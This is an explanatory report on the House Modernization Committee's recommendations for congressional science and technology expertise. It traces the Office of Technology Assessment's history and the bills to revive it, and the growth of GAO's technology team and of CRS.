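# Science and technology expertise for Congress: the recommendations of the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress

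## The committee, and how Congress gets advice on technology

The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress was a temporary committee, half Democrats and half Republicans, that studied how the House works. Between 2019 and 2022 it passed 202 recommendations for improving the House. Several concerned science and technology, subjects that members of Congress vote on constantly but that few have any training in. The committee proposed bringing back, in a new form, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that had studied new technologies for Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. It asked for a permanent legal basis for the technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and for better service from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). It also wanted the House to keep more of its expert staff and make better use of fellows, specialists whom outside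 organizations usually pay to spend a fixed term in a congressional office. By December 2026 the House had done a good part of what it could do alone, but OTA still had no funding and the GAO team still lacked a permanent legal basis. A bill to create a successor to OTA reached the House only in the last week of October, and it specified no funding, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026).

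### The Select Committee

The House created the committee in January 2019, in the rules package that opened the 116th Congress (a Congress is the two-year term between elections). It planned for the committee to last a year, but a long government shutdown delayed the start. In November 2019 the House extended the committee to the end of that Congress, and in December 2020 Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced that it would continue for two more years. By then the committee had passed 97 recommendations. It passed another 105 before it closed, and set them out in its *Final Report* (2022).

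Derek Kilmer, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the committee throughout. The vice chair was first Tom Graves and then William Timmons, both Republicans. A recommendation needed two-thirds of the votes, or eight with all twelve members present, so neither party could pass anything without at least two votes from the other. House committees normally give about two-thirds of their money and staff posts to the majority party, but this one had a single budget and staff. The voting rule kept out ideas that split the parties, yet a plan to revive OTA passed even though a Republican Congress had closed the agency and some Republicans had long called it biased.

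### What a recommendation can do

The House gave the committee power to investigate and propose changes but not to write legislation, so its recommendations were not binding and depended on others to carry them out.

The easiest recommendations to carry out needed only one office. The Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the House's business services, set up programs that give members' offices a contact for technology problems. The Government Accountability Office began publishing a yearly estimate of what the government could save by following its advice. The Select Committee's staff met with such offices before a vote to agree on workable wording, and asked them afterwards what was causing delays.

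Other changes required a House vote. On March 10, 2020, the House passed H.Res.756, which combined most of the committee's early proposals and, among other things, directed CRS to quickly produce short fact sheets on pressing topics. *Introduction from Chair Derek Kilmer and Vice Chair Tom Graves* gives the number of recommendations in the resolution as 24, while the committee's 2022 report gives 28 in one place and 30 in another. The resolution dealt mainly with the House's own affairs. The drafters left out a proposal on lobbying disclosure because it would have changed federal law, which would have required Senate approval. They also left out the OTA proposal because outside studies were under way and the committee wanted more time to consider it.

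Congress creates a body and funds it separately. An authorization is a law that creates the body and sets its duties, and an appropriation gives it money for a year. The Senate has to pass both. The House's modernization projects got their own account in fiscal 2021, with $2 million. Congress raised that to $10 million a year for 2023 to 2025, then cut it to $4 million for 2026.

Proposals that require a change in statute take the longest to carry out. Recommendation 141, to make GAO's technology team permanent, is one of these, and in July 2026 a draft bill to do so, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, still needed sponsors. Even modest proposals can stall when they require a change in the law. The Select Committee wanted the House to consider paying its staff twice a month instead of once, which would have required such a change. A study estimated the cost at $2 million to $4.8 million, not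 including a new payroll system. The Committee on House Administration's *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress* now lists the idea as closed and not implemented.

Shortly before it ended, the Select Committee recommended creating a permanent body to continue its work. In early 2023 the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the House's internal business, set up a Subcommittee on Modernization with two members from each party. Unlike the Select Committee, the subcommittee can write bills. It also reviewed the Select Committee's recommendations with the offices responsible for them. The Select Committee had reported in December 2022 that 65 percent were implemented, but the subcommittee's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024) lists 67, or a third, as fully implemented.

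The subcommittee's more recent count, reported in Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026), was 152 recommendations closed, 71 of them fully implemented. The closed total also includes recommendations whose problem was solved another way, those only partly carried out where the rest looks unlikely, and those that another office has started on. In August 2026 the subcommittee, now called the Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation (2026), listed 31 as still open, 18 of which other committees or the House leadership would have to take up. That leaves 19 of the 202 recommendations unaccounted for. The subcommittee has probably given up on these, since it excluded such cases from its closed total in 2024.

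### The pacing problem

The Select Committee took its explanation of why Congress struggles with technology from three political scientists, Marci Harris, Claire Abernathy and Kevin Esterling. They use the term "pacing problem" to mean that technology changes faster than Congress can absorb it. *Modernize and Revitalize House Technology*, a chapter of the committee's 2020 report, describes the three forms of the problem that they distinguish.

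The external pacing problem is Congress's inability to understand and respond to technological change in society at large, so that laws and oversight fall behind. AI policy is an example. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), which supports bringing back OTA, lists decisions now before Congress, including whether to override state AI laws and how to control exports of chips and models, power data centers, and protect children and workers. It argues that each decision depends on disputed technical facts, such as what AI systems can do and whether safety evaluations are reliable.

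The inter-branch pacing problem is that executive branch agencies adopt new technology for their own operations sooner than Congress does, and Congress then has trouble overseeing them. For example, if an agency uses software to sort benefit claims, a committee that has never worked with anything similar will find it hard to judge whether the agency is using it well.

The internal pacing problem concerns Congress's own computers: the devices, software and networks that members and staff use for their daily work.

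Most of the chapter's twelve recommendations deal with this internal problem, covering subjects such as bulk buying of equipment, the House's information technology office and outside vendors. The chapter also includes the OTA proposal. The committee wrote that rethinking OTA would help relieve individual offices of buying and managing technology, which the old OTA had never done. Because the chapter mixes these subjects, a high count of finished technology recommendations is little evidence of whether members understand AI any better. The House can raise that count by replacing its own software, which requires no outside approval.

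### Where a member takes a technical question

Suppose a House member has to vote on a bill that would require AI developers to test their models before release, and wants to know whether such tests are reliable.

The member would first ask personal staff, the aides in the member's own office. An aide there typically handles several policy areas and is seldom a specialist in any of them. Staff of the committee handling the bill know more. They draft the bill's text and find witnesses for hearings. But most of them work for one party's side of the committee, and turnover is high among both personal and committee staff.

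The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, works only for Congress. Its analysts answer questions from any member or committee and write background reports. If a member asked about AI testing, they could explain what methods exist, what current law requires and where experts disagree. They would draw mostly on published work and would not tell the member how to vote.

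GAO audits and investigates federal programs, and it can go into an agency to do so. It could find out, for instance, whether a government testing program does what Congress paid for. Such work usually begins with a request from a committee, takes months, and ends in recommendations to the agency. GAO also writes technology assessments, which describe a technology's likely good and bad effects and present policy options. It produced 16 of them between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and in 2019 it formed a team for them, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). The Congressional Budget Office, the third of the larger support agencies, would tell the member what the bill might cost, but not whether the tests work.

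Members do not always know that this help exists. The Subcommittee on Modernization found that the support agencies had sometimes neglected to make themselves known in Congress. GAO has since assigned a senior director to every House office as a point of contact, and its chief scientist holds drop-in sessions for staff.

Congress can get outside advice from universities, companies, the executive agencies and the National Academies, which gather experts to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2006 that none of these quite meets Congress's needs. He wrote that members often want someone they can trust to lay out their options, with the pros and cons of each, rather than tell them what to do. University research seldom arrives when Congress needs it or in a form that busy generalists can use, and members have to wonder whether outside authors have an agenda.

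### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress once had its own agency for advice on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In the 1960s, members complained that nearly all their technical advice came from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees often had to rely on the scientists who had thought up a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In October 1972, Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which set up OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Congress was to consider OTA's findings along with other factors when deciding whether to support, manage or regulate a technology.

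A Technology Assessment Board governed the office. Six senators and six representatives sat on it, three from each party in each chamber, along with OTA's director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board set policy, appointed the director for a term of up to six years, and could issue subpoenas. An advisory council of twelve reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. Ten of its members came from outside government, chosen for their standing in science, engineering or public life, and the heads of GAO and CRS were the other two.

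Only a few people could start an OTA study. A committee chair could request one, either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also request one, and its director could start one after consulting the board. An ordinary member who wanted a study had to persuade one of these people first.

Once a study began, OTA's staff defined its scope, hired contractors, consulted experts and interested groups, and put the draft through peer review. The law barred the office from having laboratories. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for the office's last decade, and its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. A finished assessment described options for Congress and their probable consequences, without recommending any of them. OTA produced roughly 750 publications in a little over two decades, including background papers, case studies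 and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

The Congressional Research Service has collected the complaints that built up over those years.

- **Slow.** Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown recalled that a study could take 18 months or more. In OTA's early years some critics had objected to the opposite, that it wrote too many short analyses.
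- **Biased.** The sharpest dispute was over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls in 1984 but charged that at least one of its divisions had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted" in 1988.
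- **Costly.** At a 1979 hearing a Senate subcommittee chairman passed on allegations that many OTA contracts had run over budget or over time. OTA answered that it had changed the scope of the contracts as its studies took shape.
- **Duplicative.** Senators were already asking in 1979 whether OTA repeated the work of GAO, CRS and the Congressional Budget Office.

In 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the size of government, the main charge against OTA became that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, agreed that OTA's professionals had done good work but argued that CRS and GAO both had science staff who could do the same. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, that CRS was busy with members' requests, and that both faced cuts. A House amendment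 would have moved OTA's functions to CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked too differently and that a merger would damage CRS, and the transfer never happened.

Congress appropriated $3.6 million for fiscal 1996 to close the Office of Technology Assessment but did not repeal the Technology Assessment Act. The office's board, council and director's post remain in federal law but are vacant. Congress could restart the office with an appropriation and new appointments.

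## Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

On July 25, 2019, in its first year, the Select Committee passed recommendation 17, to reestablish an improved version of OTA, together with nine other proposals on House technology. FedScoop reported that the vote was unanimous.

### What the committee proposed

The recommendation gave the new office five tasks:

- study and recommend emerging technologies
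- give members' offices nonpartisan information and policy analysis
- help other legislative branch agencies examine new technologies
- focus on general oversight and policy
- arrange peer reviews of technologies that Congress might use.

The committee wanted to rename OTA the Congressional Technology and Innovation Lab. The Lab would study and test new technologies on its own initiative. The committee wrote that the old OTA had waited for directives, although OTA's director could also start a study after consulting the board. The Lab would draw its staff of nonpartisan experts, visiting professors and graduate students from companies, national laboratories and other institutions. It would work with the Chief Administrative Officer and House Information Resources (HIR), the House's IT office, to share its results with House offices.

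The plan combines policy analysis, such as explaining a technology to members who have to decide whether to fund or regulate it, with testing products that House offices might use. The committee clearly had product testing in mind for much of the plan. In the same chapter, it listed "the new OTA" among the bodies that should help HIR plan its own reform, and it ended its case for the Lab by writing that Congress needed an in-house agency to help members communicate with and serve constituents.

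The mixture probably comes from a misunderstanding of what the old office did. The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress described OTA as having had a narrow mandate to advise Congress on procurement, security and technology, and to identify wasteful technology updates. But under the 1972 law, OTA was supposed to provide early indications of technology's good and bad effects, and its best-known dispute was over missile defense. The committee also said that OTA was supposed to help Congress develop national technology policy. It quoted Vic Fazio, a former Democratic representative from California, who had urged it to revive the office because technology affects the work of every committee.

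Testing software and analyzing policy call for different safeguards. An office that tests video software is useful only if it recommends a product. The old OTA set out policy options without choosing among them, which was one of its main defenses against charges of bias. The committee did not explain how the Lab would keep the two jobs separate. It also gave no budget or staff size and did not mention a governing board, although a reinstated OTA would presumably have kept the one in the 1972 law.

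### What happened to the proposal

In May, before the July vote, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019) reported that House Democrats were proposing $6 million for OTA in the fiscal 2020 bill that funds Congress itself. The money stayed in the House version, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), but the final act gave OTA nothing. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributed the failure largely to a review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration. The review favored strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small advisory office.

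H.Res.756, the package the House passed in March 2020, also left out recommendation 17. Its technology title, printed in the Congressional Record's *Moving Our Democracy and Congressional Operations Towards Modernization Resolution* (2020), covers the other nine technology proposals of July 2019. The omission probably made little practical difference, because a House resolution cannot appropriate money and OTA needed an appropriation.

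Supporters kept asking Congress to revive OTA. In April 2024 Mark Takano, a California Democrat who has led most of the revival efforts, asked House appropriators to fund the office or at least order a follow-up to the Academy's study. In July 2025 Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) requested $6 million for fiscal 2026 to begin rebuilding it. They said an earlier attempt had cleared committee by voice vote, but negotiators left it out of the final package.

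Even so, the Levin Center's *Modernization Committee Recommendations* (2024), a list of the committee's oversight recommendations, marks numbers 17 and 84 as "partially implemented". Number 84 called for more policy staff, including at a restored OTA. The list gives no reason for the label, but the likely one is the growth of GAO and CRS. Takano (2024) told appropriators that Congress had acted on only one part of the Academy's advice, by giving both agencies more money for science and technology. Members therefore get more of the information and analysis that recommendation 17 asked for, but Congress has not carried out the recommendation at all if its first word, "reestablish", is read literally.

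### The revival bills

Takano also tried to change the 1972 law while the appropriations requests were failing. In September 2019, he and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, introduced a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and make it more responsive to members. The same day, Rep. Mark Takano (2019) announced a Senate version from Democrat Mazie Hirono and Republican Thom Tillis. Backers wanted to "shed the baggage of the past", according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*.

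The House bill attracted 51 Democrats and one Republican but died in committee, as LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) records. A second version, introduced in February 2022, also died there. The third, from July 2023, had 11 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. The Select Committee's unanimous vote evidently did not lead to Republican support in the wider House.

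Takano introduced the current bill, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026, with Democrats Foster, Don Beyer and Sean Casten and Republican Jay Obernolte of California. The new office would report on scientific and technological trends of national importance. It would have to answer questions within two weeks, Will reported, and could take on scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work.

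Several of these ideas were already in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), a bill whose sponsors hoped to correct the faults of the old OTA. Under the bill, any member or committee could have asked for an assessment. The board would have reviewed the request, and the office would have decided whether to accept it and explained the decision. For smaller requests, the office could have skipped the board and given a briefing, an informal answer or help wording a bill, drawing on research it already had. It could also have shared preliminary findings before a study was finished.

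The 2023 bill had two provisions on party balance. Leaders of both parties in each chamber would have appointed the board jointly, whereas the 1972 law leaves the choice to the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore. The office would also have had to carry out equal numbers of assessments for each party every year, as far as practicable. If one party had requested far fewer assessments than the other, the office might have had to turn down useful requests or let the numbers become unequal.

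The 2023 bill contained neither the two-week deadline nor the one-year limit on experts' leave. The table compares the three designs and uses the 2023 text where it helps show the sponsors' approach.

| | Old OTA | Congressional Technology and Innovation Lab | Congressional Office of Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main work** | Long studies of a technology's effects, with policy options | Policy analysis, and testing technology for House offices | Quick answers, and reports on trends of national importance |
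| **Who can start a study** | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | The Lab itself, without waiting for a directive | Any member or committee, the board, or the director after consulting the board (2023 bill) |
| **Speed** | Often 18 months or more | No deadline | Two weeks for questions |
| **Staff** | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | Experts, visiting professors and graduate students | May include experts on leave for up to a year |
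| **Link to other offices** | Heads of GAO and CRS sat on its advisory council | Shares results through the House's administrative and IT offices | Coordinates with GAO and CRS |
| **Money** | $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 | None stated | None stated |

The new bill covers the policy half of the committee's plan but largely omits the testing of House software. It is therefore closer to the original OTA than to the Lab, though it includes the Lab's idea of visiting experts.

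When the sponsors introduced H.R. 10946, Congress had about two months left on its calendar. The bill will die unless it becomes law before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passes, the office would still need an appropriation to open.

### The arguments over revival

The oldest objection to reviving OTA is that GAO and CRS can do its work, and this objection is stronger now than in 1995. Senator Inouye could reply then that GAO employed auditors, not scientists. GAO has since formed a technology team, and both agencies have taken over part of OTA's former role. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that keeps OTA's archive, answers that the agencies have different jobs. Its *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes GAO as mainly evaluating existing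 programs and CRS as having to provide rapid information on every subject before Congress. The new office would deal only with technology and offer both quick responses and long studies. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader, argues that Congress cannot keep up with its need for reliable data while it depends almost entirely on GAO and CRS.

The first reply describes GAO too narrowly, since GAO also writes technology assessments. A better case for a separate office is that its staff would have no other duties, so they would not have to set a technology study aside for an audit or a question about farm subsidies. Whether that is worth the overhead of another agency depends on how well GAO's team already serves members.

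Members complained that OTA's reports arrived after they had voted, and the bill's two-week deadline addresses that real complaint. But CRS already gives members short answers to their questions. The more time the new office spent doing the same, the more it would resemble a second CRS with a narrower subject. Long assessments would be more distinctive, but they could not be completed in two weeks.

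Supporters usually answer the charge of bias by pointing to how OTA worked. An interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* credits the office's success partly to the balance between the two chambers and partly to its effort to avoid disputes about values. Erica Goldman, who works on policy at the Federation of American Scientists, adds in the group's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA's reputation for impartiality took most of a decade to build. By 1977, OTA's first director had resigned, the Republican vice chair of its board had left, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of seizing control of the office. Board members had also placed their aides on its staff. The board then stepped back from hiring and choosing expert panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, worked to keep the office out of party fights. In 1984, OTA refused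 a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense.

Goldman notes that by 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player". Senator Helms attacked its missile defense work the same year, so the reforms did not persuade everyone. Her history also suggests that an evenly split board is not enough, since OTA had one during the troubles of 1977 and things improved when the board gave the staff more distance. A new office could do the same without a change in the law, but it would need a board willing to hold back.

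Goldman departs from the usual explanations of the closure and writes that "OTA ultimately closed because of a lack of demand", since too few members had ever used it. She draws on the science policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what the decision-maker needs at the time). In her view, OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient.

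Under OTA's rules, most members could not request a study directly and had little reason to think of the office as theirs, which supports low demand as an explanation for its closure. But low demand does not explain why OTA closed in 1995 and not ten years earlier. In a 2024 paper for Harvard's Ash Center, Daniel Schuman and Zach Graves, two advocates of a stronger Congress, describe the closure as part of a largely symbolic effort to save money. The two accounts are compatible if the new majority's budget cuts made OTA a target and having few regular users left it with too few defenders.

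If Goldman is right, opening the office to every member may matter more than anything else in the bills. She acknowledges that it also carries a risk. Cash and his colleagues found that efforts to improve one of the three qualities usually weaken the others. Giving informal answers without going through the board would make the office more useful to busy members, but it would also bypass some of the review that protected OTA's reputation.

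The $6 million request is less than a third of OTA's last full budget, even before adjusting for inflation. In fiscal 1995, OTA spent roughly $150,000 for each of its 143 authorized positions. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 40 people, and at today's prices perhaps 20. A staff of 20 could not both answer any member's question within two weeks and produce as many long studies as OTA did, so Congress would have to increase the funding or reduce the workload.

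Stephanie Bice, the Republican who chairs the House's modernization subcommittee, said of the House's own technology, "I don't think it's a money issue." She told Roll Call in August 2026 that the harder part was deciding what is important and then carrying it out. She was not discussing OTA, but her subcommittee belongs to the Committee on House Administration, where the three earlier House bills stalled.

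### Other ways to rebuild the office

Congress could reopen OTA without passing Takano's bill by appropriating money under the 1972 law and filling the vacant posts. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could put any instructions for the new office in the report that accompanies the spending bill. The only legislation needed would be that spending bill, which Congress has to pass every year. But the old limits on who can request a study would remain in the law.

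Schuman and Graves doubt that OTA's old design suits present conditions. In September 2019 they supported a modernized OTA and urged the Committee on House Administration to hold hearings on the subject (Schuman and Graves 2019). Their reading list included arguments for revival from the R Street Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, so the idea has had support on the right outside Congress. In the Harvard paper they argue that both the technical issues and the politics have changed greatly since 1995. They treat bias, structure, scale and funding as separate choices for Congress. They put bias first, including the appearance of it, because rigorous analysis needs political support to survive.

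A third possibility is an office that helps members find expertise. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, has drafted a bill to set up an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes the office as a nonpartisan hub for science and technology resources across Congress. In July 2026 the draft still needed sponsors in both chambers. The proposal resembles the advisory office that the Academy's study recommended in 2019. If GAO and CRS kept writing the studies, a hub would avoid much of the duplication that critics fear in a new OTA, but it would help less if the studies members need do not exist.

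### What the sponsors want it to do on AI

AI features heavily in the case for the 2026 bill. In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Takano warned that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future". Foster said that the speed of AI-driven change made forward-looking, nonpartisan advice more important than ever. Casten said he could judge energy technologies himself but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread chosen genes through a population. Obernolte, who gave a slightly different reason, wanted Congress to deal with complex problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation". Members who disagree about how much to regulate AI can therefore all want the office. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) also presents AI as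 a reason to revive it.

These statements are general, but the bill's provisions suggest what the office could do for a member who has to vote on mandatory tests for AI models. Within two weeks, its staff could explain which tests exist and how often they miss dangerous behavior. If the 2026 office had the powers in the 2023 bill, the staff could also help word the law so that it did not require a test developers had already abandoned. A longer assessment could compare ways of regulating. It would have to be completed much faster than OTA's assessments were, because AI developers replace their models well within 18 months.

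Staffing could be the most delicate part. In a letter to the Committee on House Administration, Rep. Mark Takano (2023) and colleagues warned that gaps in members' technical knowledge make it easy for companies to become their advisers. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues that Congress should not have to rely on a salesman's summary of a technology. Yet the bill would let the office hire people on leave from industry, which has much of the expertise in advanced AI. An engineer from an AI company could spend a year advising Congress on rules for that company and then return to it. The 2023 bill left the terms of such appointments to the board, which would have to decide what these experts may work on and what they must disclose.

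## Strengthening the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service

In October 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration published *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), the outside review that had delayed a decision on OTA. The Academy is an independent nonprofit chartered by Congress that advises governments on management.

### What the Academy recommended

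Congress had directed CRS to commission the study, so CRS was both the client and one of the agencies under review. A panel of five Academy fellows had to list the science and technology support Congress already had, assess whether Congress needed a separate body such as OTA, and say whether that body would duplicate existing services. The panel's staff interviewed 127 people, including members, congressional aides and former OTA employees.

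The panel sorted the help members want into six kinds and looked for gaps. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), which House appropriators requested, describes how the agency responded.

| Kind of help | Usual time | What the panel found in 2019 | What GAO offered by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick answers** | An hour to three weeks | CRS met the need | Comments on draft bills, sometimes within 24 hours |
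| **Introductions to outside experts** | Ongoing | Modest gap | Names of possible witnesses, and a wider network of experts |
| **Continuing advice from a specialist** | Ongoing | Modest gap | More than 90 consultations in 2024 |
| **Short and medium-length reports** | One to twelve months | Modest gap | Two-page briefs and some shorter assessments |
| **Technology assessments** | One to two years | GAO met the need | 32 published since 2019 |
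| **Horizon scanning** (looking for technologies that will matter in future) | Six to eighteen months | Gap | A first trend paper, in November 2024 |

GAO's claim that it had "substantially closed the gaps" is its own assessment, and it is more convincing for short reports than for horizon scanning. The panel wanted a horizon scan every year. GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), reports in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that the agency published its second trend paper, on neural implants, general-purpose robots and orbital debris, in April 2026. The panel had also recommended an independent review within two years of the changes, and Takano was still asking for one in 2024.

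The panel compared three ways to fill the gaps. It scored each on how well it would meet members' needs, how easily Congress could set it up, and how likely it was to last. It gave the most weight to members' needs.

- **Build up GAO and CRS.** This scored high on ease and durability but only medium on meeting needs.
- **Create a new agency.** This scored high on meeting needs, medium on ease and low on durability.
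- **Build up GAO and CRS and add a small adviser's office.** This scored high on needs and durability and medium on ease, and the panel chose it.

The new office would have had a budget of about $5 million and up to ten staff, under a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor whom House and Senate leaders would jointly appoint. It would have done the horizon scanning, helped committees hire their own science advisers, and led a council to keep GAO and CRS from repeating each other's work.

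The panel decided against a new agency mainly because it doubted that the agency would survive. Congress needs the Congressional Budget Office to complete its budget resolution, but it can pass laws without a technology agency, which makes such an agency an easy target for cuts. The panel also expected some overlap if three bodies worked on the same subject. The new agency's high score for meeting needs was an assumption, since there was no agency to observe.

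The panel considered restoring OTA's funding, but only to fill the gaps it had found. Under this option, OTA would write medium-length reports and scan for emerging issues, while GAO kept the technology assessments. The panel therefore never scored an OTA that did its old job, so the study is weaker evidence against reviving that role than OTA's critics might suppose.

Congress has built up GAO and CRS but has not created the adviser's office.

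### GAO's technology team

GAO had started to expand before the panel reported. It began writing technology assessments in 2002, as a pilot that Congress had ordered, and hired its first chief scientist in 2008. In January 2019, after encouragement from appropriators, it formed the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). The team writes technology assessments, audits federal science programs and publishes guides for agencies on topics such as estimating project costs. It also has an Innovation Lab, which builds data tools for auditors.

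The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team had 49 people in 2019. GAO planned to expand it to 70 by that autumn and to 140 over the next two or three years. The team had 136 people in fiscal 2022, 157 in 2023 and 166 at the end of fiscal 2024, of whom 42 held doctorates. The 2024 total is larger than the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in its last decade, but STAA's staff also audit federal programs, which OTA's did not.

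A technology assessment begins when Congress requests one or GAO decides on its own to study a subject. GAO assembles a team and sets the scope with help from 15 to 25 outside experts, most of whom it finds through the National Academies. The team then reads the research, interviews people in government, industry and universities, and decides on its main findings. Outside experts and the relevant federal agencies review the draft. The process usually takes one to two years and produces a report of 50 to 200 pages.

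GAO's early assessments left out policy options, which had been a standard part of OTA's, but newer ones include them. A 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which aims to restore or replace damaged tissue, gave policymakers 11 options, such as making it easier for small companies to consult federal regulators.

Some of the people the Academy interviewed in 2019 thought GAO did this work well, while others said its assessments lacked the depth of OTA's. This disagreement is hard to settle because the interviewees did not agree on what a good assessment should achieve. GAO has since published a handbook on its methods, after a year of public comment.

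STAA writes Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page briefs for members who are short of time. Each takes about three months to produce, and STAA had issued 53 by February 2025. It had also completed 67 audits since 2019, in which it made 210 recommendations to federal agencies. The agencies had carried out 94 of them.

GAO gives priority to work required by law and to requests from committee leaders, so a junior member has little more chance of getting a full study from GAO than from the old OTA. Members can still ask for a briefing or for comments on a bill, and GAO sometimes considers their interests when choosing its own subjects. GAO wrote its 2023 assessment of fusion energy for four committees and eight individual members.

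The Select Committee addressed Congress's limited awareness of GAO in recommendation 135, which it adopted in December 2021 and published in *Recommendations to Foster Collaboration and Civility in Congress* (2022). The committee suggested sessions for new members, a better website, user surveys and a GAO presence in the House. GAO now holds science talks in a House office building, and staff from 14 committees and 50 members' offices attended in roughly the first year. In 2024, senior GAO officials contacted more than 150 members who did not lead a committee or subcommittee.

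### A shrinking agency

STAA grew when GAO's budget was growing, but GAO is now losing staff. Its appropriation was $811.9 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, while pay and health insurance costs rose. For fiscal 2027, Brown asked the Senate for $860.1 million, a 5.9 percent increase.

Most of that increase would only offset a $41 million drop that GAO expected in money from other sources, such as fees, rent and special funds for disaster audits. Its total budget would grow by less than 1 percent. Even if Congress granted the full request, GAO planned to reduce its full-time positions from 3,353 to 3,210, which would be about 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

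GAO had hoped to expand STAA to 175 people in fiscal 2025, but the cuts make much further growth unlikely. They may also affect technology assessments more than other work. At least 95 percent of GAO's resources go to legal mandates and requests from Congress, but GAO often starts technology assessments on its own initiative so that they are ready before committees ask. These self-initiated studies are the easiest to postpone when staff are short.

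### Making the team permanent

In recommendation 141, also from December 2021, the Select Committee asked Congress to authorize STAA and make it a permanent part of GAO. The committee praised the team for supplying technology advice that Congress badly needed while it had no OTA. But Congress had never defined in law the team's mission, its services or its long-term role within GAO. The Select Committee wanted GAO's oversight committee to settle the team's powers, structure, oversight and funding, in consultation with the House science committee. Nearly five years later, the proposal had advanced only as far as a draft bill, the Tech FUTURES Act.

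GAO set up STAA under its existing powers, so the team does not need a new law to continue its present work. The Academy's panel thought GAO could also use those powers to expand the team. But a future head of GAO could use them to shrink the team or merge it with another. CRS did something similar to the science policy division it had created in 1964, disbanding it in a 1999 reorganization and moving the staff to other units.

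A statute could require GAO to keep the team and could specify which services it must provide and who may request them, but it could not guarantee the team's budget.

Congress could go further and give STAA its own line in the annual spending bill, so that GAO could not shift the money to audits. The argument for this independence is that auditing and technology assessment require different habits. Auditors measure existing programs against a standard, while technology assessments compare choices that nobody has tried yet. Several people told the National Academy of Public Administration that GAO's audit culture would hinder assessments, or that assessments would suffer because the same specialists also worked on audits. The Academy's panel did not think the two jobs were incompatible, but it recommended a core group within STAA that would do no audits, and left GAO free to propose another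 solution.

GAO sees the mixture as an advantage. In 2024 STAA's specialists contributed to 212 reports across the agency. GAO's scientists and policy analysts also spent years studying how to treat radioactive waste at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, and GAO credits the resulting recommendations with $13 billion in financial benefits. Its officials told the Academy that the agency had changed before. It began in 1921 by checking payment vouchers and started evaluating programs in the 1970s.

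The Hanford case is good evidence that having scientists nearby helps auditors. Critics doubt that having auditors nearby helps technology assessments, and the case provides less evidence on that question.

A separate budget line would protect STAA from GAO's managers, but it would also expose it to cuts by appropriators, as OTA was. The panel expected technology work at GAO and CRS to last partly because those agencies already had broad support. Congress could keep that protection by leaving STAA's money in GAO's general budget and requiring by law a minimum number of staff for technology assessments.

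### The Congressional Research Service

CRS already specializes in quick answers, so the recommendations for it deal mostly with how it serves its users. In fiscal 2018 its staff of about 600 handled 62,769 confidential requests and issued more than 3,000 new or updated publications. CRS does not write formal technology assessments, and it looks only about two Congresses (four years) ahead.

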